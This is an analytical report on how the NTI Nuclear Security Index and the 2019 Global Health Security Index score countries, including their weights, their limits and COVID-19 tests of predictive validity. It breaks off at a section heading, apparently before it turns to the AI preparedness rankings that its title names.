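# The Nuclear Security Index and the Global Health Security Index as models for ranking countries on AI preparedness

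## The Nuclear Security Index and how it scores countries, 2012 to 2026

The NTI Nuclear Security Index (NTI Index) ranks countries by how well they protect materials that could go into a nuclear bomb and nuclear plants that a saboteur might attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, has published it seven times since January 2012, each time with the research business of the Economist Group. In 2019 NTI and its partners applied the method to epidemics in the Global Health Security Index. Since 2025 several organisations have begun to assess countries' readiness for AI risks in a similar way.

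All of these are composite indices, which combine many separate measurements into a single score for something nobody can observe directly, such as economic competitiveness. Nuclear security is harder to measure because governments deliberately keep much of it secret. Researchers therefore pick things they can look up, such as whether the law requires background checks on staff at nuclear sites, and add up the answers. Each measured component is called an indicator, and its share of the total is its weight.

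### Why NTI built a ranking

According to NTI, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one nuclear explosive device. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235, while ordinary reactor fuel contains 3 to 5%. In January 2012, such materials were stored at hundreds of sites in 32 countries. Sam Nunn, the former US senator who co-chaired NTI, argued in the foreword to the first edition, NTI (2012), that terrorists would go where the material was most vulnerable, whatever the size of the stock, and that global security was therefore "only as strong as the weakest link in the chain".

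Before the Nuclear Security Index, nobody had published a comparison of how well countries protected their nuclear materials. IAEA inspectors check whether a government is diverting civilian material into weapons, not whether the material is safe from theft, and much of what the agency learns is confidential. Governments had not even agreed on which precautions mattered most. NTI hoped that an independent international body would eventually take over the comparison, and planned to produce it until then.

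Nunn wrote that the aim was neither to congratulate some countries nor to chastise others. In the same report, Roger Howsley, who ran the World Institute for Nuclear Security and advised on the project, described the theory behind the index more bluntly. He said countries would want to climb the rankings and would have to become more open to do so.

### From yes-or-no questions to a score

NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* explains that the 2023 edition begins by sorting countries into three rankings. The first covers security against theft in the 22 countries with at least 1 kilogram of weapons-usable material (highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium, or the plutonium in unused mixed-oxide fuel). The second covers another 153 countries and Taiwan, which hold less than that amount but whose territory smugglers could use. The third covers sabotage in places with reactors or similar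 facilities, and a country can appear in it as well as in one of the others.

For the 22 countries with material, the researchers then answer 74 questions, grouped into 21 indicators and five categories. They prefer yes-or-no questions, which are crude, because a second team working from the same documents ought to reach the same score. For example, a country earns one point if it requires nuclear facilities to have protection from a cyber attack and zero if it doesn't. Some questions have a longer scale, such as the one on the number of nuclear sites, where a country with 100 or more gets 0 and a country with only one gets 3.

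The answers come from laws, government publications, academic work, news reports and the Economist group's own country-risk ratings. Under this public-evidence rule, a country gets credit only for what published sources show. NTI relaxes the rule slightly. For the 2023 edition, it sent preliminary scores to 49 governments and gave them three and a half months to dispute answers or supply unpublished information. Twenty-six replied. Where there was no public information and no reply, the researchers gave a zero or used a substitute measure. For example, where the army guarded the material, they judged the protection by the army's sophistication.

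The arithmetic has four steps:

1. Add up a country's points on an indicator, divide by the maximum, and multiply by 100.
2. Multiply each indicator by its weight within the category and sum the results.
3. Normalise the category score, that is, put it on a common scale from 0 to 100, with the formula (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values among the countries in the ranking.
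4. Multiply each category by its own weight and sum again.

Australia, the leader in 2023, serves as NTI's worked example.

| Category | What it covers | Weight (%) | Australia's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and Sites | Size of the stock, number of sites, transport, whether the stock is growing | 19 | 94 | 17.9 |
| Security and Control Measures | Rules on physical protection, accounting, insiders, cybersecurity | 27 | 89 | 24.0 |
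| Global Norms | Treaties, voluntary commitments, published assurances | 19 | 96 | 18.2 |
| Domestic Commitments and Capacity | National laws that carry out the treaties, an independent regulator | 19 | 100 | 19.0 |
| Risk Environment | Political stability, governance, corruption, terrorism | 16 | 89 | 14.2 |
| Overall | | 100 | | 93 |

Normalisation made no difference here because the lowest and highest values in the data were 0 and 100. It can change scores considerably when the range is narrower. If the lowest value rose to 20 and the highest stayed at 100, a country with a raw score of 60 would see its normalised score fall from 60 to 50 without having changed anything.

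The weights are the judgment of NTI and the Economist researchers, who set them after discussions with an international panel of nuclear security experts. Users who disagree can enter their own weights, and those who don't know which categories matter most can choose neutral weights, which count every category equally. NTI also supplies weights from principal components analysis, a statistical procedure that favours whatever accounts for most of the variation between countries. These are very different from the standard weights, with 40% for Security and Control Measures and 3% for Quantities and Sites. NTI warns against using them to rank countries, because the procedure doesn't measure importance. But the 3% suggests that the size of a country's stock has little to do with how it behaves on everything else, and that the overall score combines two rather separate things.

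The score combines exposure and precaution. Quantities and Sites and Risk Environment together carry 35% of the score, and they mostly describe how much material there is to steal and how dangerous the surroundings are. In 2012, for example, the United States scored 22 out of 100 on Quantities and Sites and tied with Belgium for 13th place overall. It would have come second but for the number of its nuclear sites, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012).

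### Seven editions and four summits

The list of countries with material shrank from 32 in the 2012 edition to 25 in 2014, 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2018, where it has stayed. Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam dropped off in the 2014 edition, Uzbekistan in 2016, and Argentina and Poland in 2018. NTI added the sabotage ranking in 2016 and placed Finland first among 45 states.

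The index's questions have changed between editions, which would normally make scores from different years useless for comparison. NTI deals with this by backscoring, which means applying the revised questions to earlier years using information that researchers could have found at the time. A country's score for a past year can therefore change. Australia's 2023 score was 93 when NTI first published it and is 92 in the 2026 edition.

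The timing is evidence against crediting the ranking for ten countries giving up all or most of their bomb material. Nineteen countries and Taiwan had already eliminated their stocks before the first edition appeared. In 2010, leaders from 47 countries met in Washington for the first of four Nuclear Security Summits, where heads of government made public pledges and came back two years later to report on them. Ukraine promised at that meeting to give up its highly enriched uranium. The last of it left the country in March 2012, about two months after NTI published its first ranking, which is too little time to arrange such a shipment. NTI's own *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023) credits the summits with securing commitments from scores of countries.

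The years after the last summit in 2016 provide better evidence, because the ranking continued without the summits. NTI (2020) found fewer countries improving in all three rankings than in 2018. In 2023 it reported the first outright regression among countries with materials or facilities, and no country has left the list of those holding materials since the 2018 edition. Relations between the nuclear powers also worsened in those years, so we can't isolate the effect of ending the summits. But if publishing a ranking were enough to make governments act, some of the earlier progress should have continued.

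The index most plausibly has a smaller role as a checklist that officials and campaigners can cite. At the launch of the 2014 edition, NTI's president, Rohlfing (2014), criticized the United States because Congress had still not passed legislation despite a commitment made in 2010. The Center for Public Integrity also reported that year that, according to NTI, the United States had lost points partly for leaving H-Canyon, a Cold War plant in South Carolina that produced bomb fuel, off the list of sites open to IAEA inspection. Some governments seem to value the index. Britain's score had risen five points in the 2026 edition, and its energy department co-hosted the launch in Vienna, according to the invitation to NTI's *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026).

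There is little evidence that the ranking has brought the greater openness Howsley expected. NTI has given credit for public declarations of nuclear stocks since 2012, but only four of the 22 countries with material (Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom) have declared their highly enriched uranium every year over the past decade.

### The American and Russian declines of 2026

The seventh edition came out in September 2026. The United States fell ten points to 66, which put it 14th of 22, between France and China. NTI's *Findings* calls this the largest drop by any country between editions. Russia fell seven points to 47, level with Pakistan. Russia had produced about 4,000 kilograms of new weapons-usable material since 2023, enough for more than 300 weapons, and it had suspended international cooperation on security. The United States and Russia together hold 79% of the world's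 weapons-usable material, so their scores matter more than most.

The biggest cause of the US decline, according to NTI (2026), was the loss of independence at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants. NTI blames three executive orders from 2025, which it says also undermined accepted principles of security culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that make staff take security seriously. Suspended international cooperation also contributed. No theft from an American site caused the decline, and NTI does not trace it to weaker fences or fewer guards. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *How The NRC Lost Its Independence* reports that President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, moved some of the agency's authority to the Department of Energy and required White House review of all its draft rules. The administration says the changes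 will reduce red tape.

Whether a country has an independent regulator is a single yes-or-no question. In 2023 it carried 41% of a category worth 19% of the total, or about eight points out of 100. If the researchers changed the answer for the United States from yes to no, and the 2026 weights are close to those of 2023, that change accounts for most of the ten-point drop.

The largest fall in the index's history is useful as an early warning, because a regulator that answers to the White House may well write weaker rules in future. But the Commission does not oversee the nuclear weapons complex, where the Department of Energy guards much of the country's bomb material under its own orders. The fall therefore reflects a change at an agency with no say over many of the sites a thief would most want to enter, which makes it better evidence about American institutions than about how hard those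 sites are to rob.

### Rules on paper and the Y-12 break-in

NTI has been open about this limit from the start. The 2012 report says that the index is not a review of "guns, guards, and gates", and that governments must judge for themselves how well those work. Researchers cannot visit the sites, and nobody publishes details such as the thickness of the walls. NTI instead assumes that a country with the right laws is more likely to have sound security at each facility than a country without them.

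In January 2012 the Nuclear Security Index gave the United States 100 out of 100 for Security and Control Measures, tied for first with Australia, Hungary and the United Kingdom, and 100 on the indicator for on-site physical protection. Months later, on 28 July, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the wall and waited for someone to arrive. The Energy Department's inspector general later found that guards had responded poorly to alarms and that important security equipment had been out of order.

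The activists took nothing, and a single failure does not refute a claim about what is more likely. American rules were strict by international standards, and the score of 100 reflected that accurately, but a minister who read it as a prediction of how the guards would behave would have been badly misled. The 2023 edition's questions on physical protection would not have revealed the problem either. They cover whether protection is mandatory, whether the authorities review it on site, whether the country has defined the threat that guards must be able to defeat, and whether the rules require tests, but not whether the guards passed those tests.

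Even a question that measured on-site physical protection perfectly would have changed the total only slightly. On-site physical protection made up 20% of a category worth 27% of the total in 2023, so a country that scored zero on it would lose a little over five points. Subtracting that from the US score of 78 in 2012 gives about 73, the same as France's score. The question about the regulator's independence carries more weight than all the questions about physical protection combined.

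A recent American dispute shows how much a rule can differ from how it works in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted in 2026 to replace its own mock-attack inspections with exercises that plant managers run while its staff observe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, a critic's account, compares the new version to professional wrestling. A researcher checking whether American rules require exercises could plausibly answer yes both before and after the vote.

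Secrecy also distorts the score. Israel and North Korea publish none of their nuclear security regulations, and a low mark for such a country may reflect weak security or only secrecy. NTI defends the low marks by arguing that missing information itself reduces international confidence. It also says it asks only for broad outlines and stockpile figures, never for details that would help an attacker. That is a fair defence if the index measures assurance, meaning how much reason a country gives others to trust it. The defence is weaker if readers take the score as a measure of how safe the material is, as most people will with a ranking of nuclear security.

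In 2023, the United Kingdom was the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states to answer NTI's request to check its data. Ten of the 22 countries with weapons-usable nuclear material replied, and those ten hold the top ten places in the 2026 ranking. Well-run countries are probably more willing to talk to NTI, and talking to NTI probably also helps a country collect points, but the scores alone don't show how much each effect matters.

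Comparisons with other measures do little to show whether the index measures nuclear security. Among the countries with bomb material, NTI found that scores in 2023 had a correlation of 0.89 with the World Bank's measure of regulatory quality, 0.87 with an index of peacefulness and 0.76 with income per head (1 would be a perfect match). Some of this correlation is built in, because NTI also scores political stability, corruption and the quality of government. Rich, peaceful and well-run countries may also be better at guarding plutonium, but the correlations would be high too if the index mostly measured good government in general. Thefts of bomb material are too rare and too secret for anyone to check the scores against them.

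The last difficulty is that the index uses a weighted sum, which lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Nunn's argument for the project was that thieves look for the weakest link. Kazakhstan ranks 11th in 2026 with 72 points, three places above the United States, but has no regulation requiring nuclear facilities to screen staff before hiring them. Insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, according to NTI (2026), yet preventing insider threats counted for about five points out of 100 in the 2023 weights.

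## The 2019 Global Health Security Index and its debt to the nuclear index

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed at least 10,000 people in West Africa and cost Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone $2.8 billion in lost output. Nearly every review of the epidemic called for better ways to measure how ready countries were for the next one, according to *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019), the report that launched the GHS Index.

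The World Health Organization (WHO) had introduced its own tool, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), in 2016. In this voluntary evaluation, a team of national and foreign experts scores a country against benchmarks from the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on health threats that can cross borders. By May 2019, 83 countries had published their results.

### Money and a model

In February 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grantmaker concerned with global catastrophes, provided the first money for an alternative, a planning grant of $476,859, according to its *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Planning Grant for Global Health Security Index* (2017). It objected that countries could get high JEE scores while being, in its view, unprepared for a pandemic. Critics made much the same objection to the GHS Index after COVID-19 arrived. Open Philanthropy also expected an independent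 index to face less political pressure than one under WHO. It believed the Nuclear Security Index had influenced government decisions, though the timing of the nuclear clean-outs gives little support for that. Open Philanthropy left open whether governments published enough information for such an index to work.

NTI ran the project with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, the Economist Group's research business. The Robertson Foundation also contributed, and the Gates Foundation gave $250,000, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI to Launch Global Health Security Index with New Grant*. After a trial on four countries, Open Philanthropy made a second grant, of $3,556,773, in July 2018, according to Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Global Health Security Index*. Open Philanthropy described the project as modelled on the nuclear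 index. About 110 researchers and reviewers then spent more than 15,000 hours assessing 195 countries, and the results came out on 24 October 2019.

As they had for the nuclear index, the Economist researchers preferred yes-or-no questions, relied on published sources, put scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and let users change the weights. The GHS Index's panel of outside experts had more power than the nuclear panel, which had only advised on the weights. The new panel met in London in 2017 to discuss what to measure and again in 2019 for a weighting exercise, according to the index's *International Panel of Experts*.

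The health index also had a stricter rule on public evidence. NTI had accepted unpublished information from governments for the nuclear index, but a health ministry could change its country's score only by pointing to something public. The researchers sent each of the 195 governments the preliminary answers for its country, and sixteen replied. Only two of them, Canada and Finland, finished in the top ten, so talking to the researchers can't explain which countries ranked highest, although it might in the nuclear index.

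### Six categories

Cameron and colleagues divided 140 questions among 34 indicators and six categories. Three (prevention, detection and response) follow the JEE. The other three cover the health system, compliance with international norms and the risk environment. The last two have close counterparts in the nuclear index, called Global Norms and Risk Environment.

The idea of a risk environment, meaning the political, social and natural conditions that make trouble more likely, had sources besides the nuclear index. Ravi, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing a theoretical foundation for measuring global health security*, traced it to research on drug use and HIV prevention as well as to nuclear security. Several members of the GHS Index team wrote this review of 237 documents to help decide what the index should measure.

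The JEE supplied evidence as well as categories. Researchers consulted completed JEE reports for many questions, and countries also earned points in the norms category for completing and publishing one, so a government that went through the process could benefit twice. The norms category as a whole rewards commitments and reporting, which can be much stronger than a country's other capacities. Liberia, for example, ranked tenth in the world on norms, with a score of 71.5, and 176th on prevention, with 14.3.

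Ravi and colleagues doubted that JEE scores were comparable between countries or over time, because evaluators assign them subjectively. They suggested adding measures of what a system achieves in an outbreak. A disease surveillance system, for example, could be judged by how many cases it misses instead of by its size and coverage. But they warned that nobody regularly collected much of the data that better measures would need. The finished index does more to reduce subjectivity than to measure performance. It mostly records whether a country has a law, plan or system, and sometimes whether the country has recently used it.

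### How an answer becomes points

The question on vetting laboratory staff would fit in the nuclear index. Researchers checked whether a country's rules require drug tests, background checks and psychological checks for people with access to especially dangerous pathogens. A country got one point for each type of check it required. Cameron and colleagues found no evidence of such security checks in 92% of countries.

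Vetting is one of five parts of the biosecurity indicator. That indicator makes up 16.1% of the prevention category, which makes up 16.3% of the overall score, so the whole indicator is worth 2.6 points out of 100. If its five parts count equally, a country that went from no vetting to full vetting would gain about half a point.

Cameron and colleagues acknowledged that, because of the public-evidence rule, some countries scored zero on a question about laboratory tests that they could probably do. The question was based on the ten core tests that WHO says a national laboratory system should be able to perform. Six are the same everywhere, including those for influenza, HIV and tuberculosis, and each country chooses the other four. A country got 2 points if published sources showed that it could perform at least five and named them, 1 if the sources did not name them, and 0 if there was no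 evidence. Cameron and colleagues defended the rule on the grounds that a country's own health workers need to know which tests are available.

The researchers came closest to measuring performance when they looked for public evidence that a country's national emergency operations centre had, in the past year, launched a response or an exercise within 120 minutes of identifying an emergency. Few countries publish this. Most of the available information was in Joint External Evaluation (JEE) reports, some several years old, and the researchers wanted recent evidence because a country can lose the ability to respond this quickly.

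### From bomb material to an unknown disease

A country can leave the Nuclear Security Index's ranking of countries with bomb material by getting rid of its stock. Because no government can rid its country of infectious disease, the GHS Index covers every country and has no equivalent of the nuclear index's category for quantities and sites.

Precautions against epidemics are also harder to specify than nuclear security measures. Nuclear security largely depends on a limited number of guarded buildings, and a regulator can order their operators to install a fence or screen staff. Stopping an epidemic takes thousands of clinics, politicians who act on advice, and a public that cooperates for months. The 2019 framework included public confidence in government only as one of five parts of an indicator worth 2.4 points out of 100. If those parts count equally, public confidence contributed about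 as much to the total score as the vetting of laboratory staff.

Nobody knows in advance which disease a country will face, so the index uses familiar ones as substitutes. Its six common laboratory tests are for known infections, and its immunisation indicator uses measles vaccination. This is reasonable up to a point, since a laboratory that can detect influenza genes can adapt to a new virus more easily than one that can't. But the index also covers accidents and deliberate attacks, and its overall score adds these different abilities together, even though a country can be good at keeping dangerous samples locked up without being good at tracing the contacts of sick travellers.

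Unlike thefts of bomb material, though, epidemics are frequent and visible enough for outsiders to compare the scores with what happened.

### The 2019 results

The average country scored 40.2 out of 100, and the average among the 60 high-income countries was 51.9. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, followed by the Netherlands, Australia and Canada. Thailand, in sixth place with 73.2, was the only country outside the high-income group to reach the top tier, which began at 66.7. New Zealand tied for 35th with 54.0, and China came 51st with 48.2.

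The index's main finding was that "no country is fully prepared for epidemics or pandemics". This was almost inevitable, because some of the 140 questions asked about measures that no country had taken. For example, no country required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which a buyer could use to make a dangerous pathogen. The results for health systems were more informative. That category had the lowest average score, 26.4, and 131 countries fell into its bottom tier.

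The table shows how much the weights affect the US score. It gives the weighted sum of the category scores, first with the expert panel's weights and then with neutral weights of one sixth each.

| Category | World average | US score | Expert weight (%) | US points, expert weights | US points, neutral weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 34.8 | 83.1 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| Detection and reporting | 41.9 | 98.2 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
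| Rapid response | 38.4 | 79.7 | 19.2 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Health system | 26.4 | 73.8 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| International norms | 48.5 | 85.3 | 15.8 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| Risk environment | 55.0 | 78.2 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Overall | 40.2 | | 100 | 83.5 | 83.1 |

The United States' score falls from 83.51 to 83.05 before rounding. The country did well in every category, so moving weight between them changes little. The United Kingdom scored 12 points higher on rapid response, but it would overtake the United States only if that category carried more than about 44% of the total weight, with the other categories sharing the rest equally.

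Countries with uneven category scores would move further under neutral weights. Liechtenstein scored 87.9 on risk environment but only 22.9 on detection, and its total would rise from 43.5 to 46.1. Thailand would drop behind Sweden because its weakest category, risk environment, would count for more. No modest change in category weights would have removed the United States from first place, so objections to its rank have to be mainly about the questions or the evidence.

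Scores on the Global Health Security Index may partly reflect how much information governments publish. Cameron and colleagues compared the overall scores with several outside measures and found the strongest correlation, 0.78, with a United Nations index of how well governments provide services and information online. They said this probably reflected their reliance on public sources. Governments with good websites may also be better organised in general, so the correlation doesn't prove that scores depend mostly on how much governments publish. The correlation with income per head was weaker, at 0.44, compared with 0.76 for the nuclear index in 2023.

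### What the authors said the score could show

Cameron and colleagues warned that full marks did not mean "perfect national health security conditions", and that a country scoring 0 might still have some capacity. They acknowledged that public sources would miss some preparations, particularly on biosecurity, where governments may keep their rules secret. They said the index could not measure how quickly a country usually responds to an emergency, or how active its cross-ministry working groups are. They reported that most countries had not shown that their systems would work in a crisis. For example, fewer than 5% showed that they required annual tests of their emergency operations centre.

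In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins centre, said he hoped the index would help countries find gaps and track their progress. Sam Nunn called it a tool for citizens to hold officials accountable.

But Cameron and colleagues went further in places, writing that countries should know how prepared their neighbours are to "gauge the likelihood that an outbreak could spread". They said the index prioritised "functional, tested, proven capabilities for stopping outbreaks at the source", and their map labelled its highest group "most prepared". Their section on the index's constraints did not warn that a high-scoring country might handle a real pandemic badly.

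Given those claims, it is fair to test whether high-scoring countries controlled outbreaks better than low-scoring ones, but less fair to expect the overall score to rank countries by deaths from a single pandemic. Much of the prevention category, for example, covers antibiotic resistance, animal disease and laboratory security, which are important for other threats but do little to stop a respiratory virus that has already arrived.

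## COVID-19 as a test of the health index, and the revisions that followed

WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, about ten weeks after the GHS Index came out. The pandemic let researchers check the index's predictive validity, meaning how well its scores matched later outcomes. In most early tests, the match was poor. Researchers have since argued over whether the fault lay in the index or in the comparisons, and whether such an index has to predict anything at all.

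### The first comparisons

In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) compared 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as of 15 May 2020. They averaged each country's ranks on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and the share of patients who had recovered. The correlation with the index's ranking was −0.41 (p = 0.013), so countries that ranked higher on the index tended to do worse in the pandemic. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first. The United States came 32nd of the 36, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last.

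One of the four measures, the recovery rate, was close to worthless. It was 124% in New Zealand, which is impossible, and below 1% in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, presumably because of gaps in the data. Norway came 16th on deaths but 26th overall, largely because it came 35th on recoveries. Still, the two countries at the top of the index did badly even when judged only on deaths. The United Kingdom had recorded 495 deaths per million people and the United States 260, compared with 4 in New Zealand.

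Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, expected high-scoring countries to find their first case sooner and have fewer deaths. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported cases. Higher-scoring countries found their first case somewhat sooner (a correlation of −0.32 between score and days to the first case), but days to the first case correlated more strongly (−0.61) with the risk of importing the virus, estimated from air travel out of four Chinese cities. In a regression that included this risk, the score added very little.

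Countries with higher overall scores on the GHS Index tended to have more deaths per million (a correlation of 0.31), the opposite of what a preparedness index should show. WHO's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) had the same problem, with a correlation of 0.37. When Haider and colleagues adjusted for age, the index score had no significant effect on death rates by 1 July 2020, while each extra percentage point of people over 65 was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

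The detection test was weak. Nobody knew when the first infected traveller had arrived in each country, so the test measured detection time from 31 December for all of them. The regression also left out every country that had reported no case by 20 February, including any that had undetected cases, even though a detection score should predict that failure.

In *Global Health Security Index not a proven surrogate for health systems capacity*, Alhassan, Nketiah-Amponsah and colleagues (2023) later ran a regression covering all 195 countries in the index's 2021 edition. Each extra point on the index was associated with about 157,000 more cases (p = 0.009) and 1,406 more deaths (p = 0.047), but also with 0.57 more fully vaccinated people per 100. The case and death coefficients are so large that they must describe national totals, not rates per head, which means a few enormous outbreaks, above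 all the American one, strongly influence them.

### Why high-scoring countries recorded more deaths

Countries that test widely and register deaths properly detect more of their COVID-19 cases and deaths, and they also earn points on the index for their laboratories and surveillance. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided reported COVID-19 deaths by estimates of the true number from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If both had lost the same share of their people to COVID-19, the death rate in high-income countries would have appeared about eight times as high.

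Age biases the comparison in the same direction, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people and high-scoring countries tend to have more of them. Travel links do too, because they brought the virus to many rich countries early. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) traced much of the apparent link between high scores and worse outcomes to older populations and earlier outbreaks.

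The result can reverse depending only on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look*, followed 20 European countries with roughly similar age structures. The correlation between score and COVID-19 deaths per head was 0.52 at the end of July 2020, near zero at the end of 2020, −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia went from some of the lowest death rates in the group to some of the highest within a year. Studies that stopped in mid-2020 may therefore have largely measured where the virus struck first.

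If these explanations are right, the index may have been sound and the early tests of it unfair. Political explanations are less favorable to the index. Abbey and colleagues credited New Zealand's result to its government's quick action, which they contrasted with Britain's slow response. On this account, a high-scoring country can have laboratories and plans but still do badly because its leaders don't use them or its people don't trust the advice.

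Some of those decisions worked only in certain places. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compared 193 jurisdictions using excess mortality, which counts deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Islands that kept their strictest border controls for longer had lower excess mortality, even after allowing for age and income, but there was no such pattern elsewhere.

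### The index team's reply

In 2021 the people who produced the index published an analysis, *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, by Rose, Paterra and colleagues. Eight of the nine authors worked for NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security or the Economist Group's research business. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for most of the index, also funded the analysis. The researchers said the funder had no role in the design or the results.

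Rose and colleagues replied that critics had wrongly treated the index as a forecast. It lists what a country could draw on in an emergency, but can't show whether leaders will use it. They compared it to a fire inspection, which can establish that the alarms work and that staff have practised evacuating, but not whether people will leave when the alarm rings. The scores also described conditions in July 2019, so they missed any capacities a country gained or lost afterwards. A weakness might even have helped a country whose government knew about it. According to media reports, New Zealand chose its strategy partly to avoid relying on capacities that the index had found lacking. The 2019 report had also said that no country was fully prepared.

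Most of this is reasonable, but it describes a more modest index than the one published in 2019, when the team invited countries to use their neighbours' scores to judge how likely an outbreak was to spread.

For their own test, Rose and colleagues measured excess mortality per 100,000 people at 100, 300, 400 and 500 days after each country's first case, which removes some of the timing problem. They had data for 112 to 128 countries, depending on the date. The largest effects came from factors outside the index. Islands had 51 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 at 100 days and 121 fewer at 500. Each point on a 100-point scale of perceived freedom from corruption was associated with 1.9 fewer deaths at 100 days and 3.7 fewer at 500. Social cohesion was also associated with fewer deaths. So was experience of SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, but that advantage had faded by 500 days.

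Several of the index's indicators had the opposite relationship to excess deaths from the one expected. Countries with lower political and security risk had more excess deaths, and so did countries that had practised their response plans. Rose and colleagues suggested that well-governed countries count deaths more completely. That is plausible, but their regression also included perceived corruption, which overlaps with political risk, and overlapping measures in one regression can easily take opposite signs.

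The indicator on trade and travel restrictions took points away from countries that had imposed restrictions in past outbreaks without international support. This rule fits the International Health Regulations, which discourage needless border closures, but closing the border seems to have saved lives on islands during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Rose and colleagues did not answer the main complaint, because they never tested the overall score. They started with all the indicators and dropped the weakest until about two-thirds of those left were statistically significant. This method can suggest what to add to an index, but it is too flexible to show that an index works.

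### Corrected death counts and national income

The strongest evidence in the index's favour came in 2023. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, covered 183 countries and corrected for both under-reporting and age. They took IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 and calculated for each country:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at age *i* × number of people of age *i*)

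A ratio of 2 means that a country had twice as many deaths as American death rates would have produced in a population with the same age structure. The correlation between index score and excess mortality was 0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 after it, meaning that countries with higher scores then tended to have lower excess mortality. A score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.29 lower, or 0.21 lower after adjusting for GDP per head (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37). This difference is fairly modest compared with the worldwide average ratio of 1.79. The United States had the highest score but still did worse than 40 of the 57 high-income countries.

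Three of the eight authors worked at NTI and two at the Gates Foundation, which had helped to fund the index. A sixth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had co-written the 2019 report. The authors declared no competing interests. The data are public, so others can check the work, and the authors reported the result that most undermines it.

Ledesma and colleagues repeated the calculation with excess-death estimates from WHO and from *The Economist*, and the association disappeared. The income-adjusted effects were 0.07 and 0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspected that the WHO and *Economist* estimates rely too heavily on reported deaths, and pointed to a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. They may be right, but for almost all of sub-Saharan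 Africa and Asia, IHME's figures also come from a statistical model, which fills the gaps using other facts about each country. If some of those facts are correlated with wealth or the quality of health care, part of the link with the index may come from the model. The paper's conclusion that the analysis "confirms" the value of preparedness is too strong for a result that depends on which estimate of deaths is used.

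The income-adjusted result is also borderline by the paper's own standard. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, so they set a strict cut-off of p = 0.0009, which the overall score missed at p = 0.0015. The risk environment category met the cut-off easily and was the only category linked to lower mortality under all three sets of estimates. Within it, a measure of government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio, much stronger than the overall score's correlation.

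Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided relying on modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. Countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers split the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the link was no longer significant in either group in most years. Smaller groups make any effect harder to detect, and the sample leans towards richer countries. But Goldschmidt's European figures are also consistent with the link reflecting national wealth, since GDP per head predicted excess mortality (−0.71) about as well as the index did (−0.69).

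A higher overall score is probably associated with fewer deaths when researchers count deaths properly, but mostly because rich and well-governed countries score higher. There is little solid evidence that a government can learn more from the score than from its country's income and quality of administration. The most likely exception is early detection, which was still associated with lower mortality in Jang and colleagues' analysis of 2021 after they adjusted for economic status and the other five categories.

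### Whether an index has to predict anything

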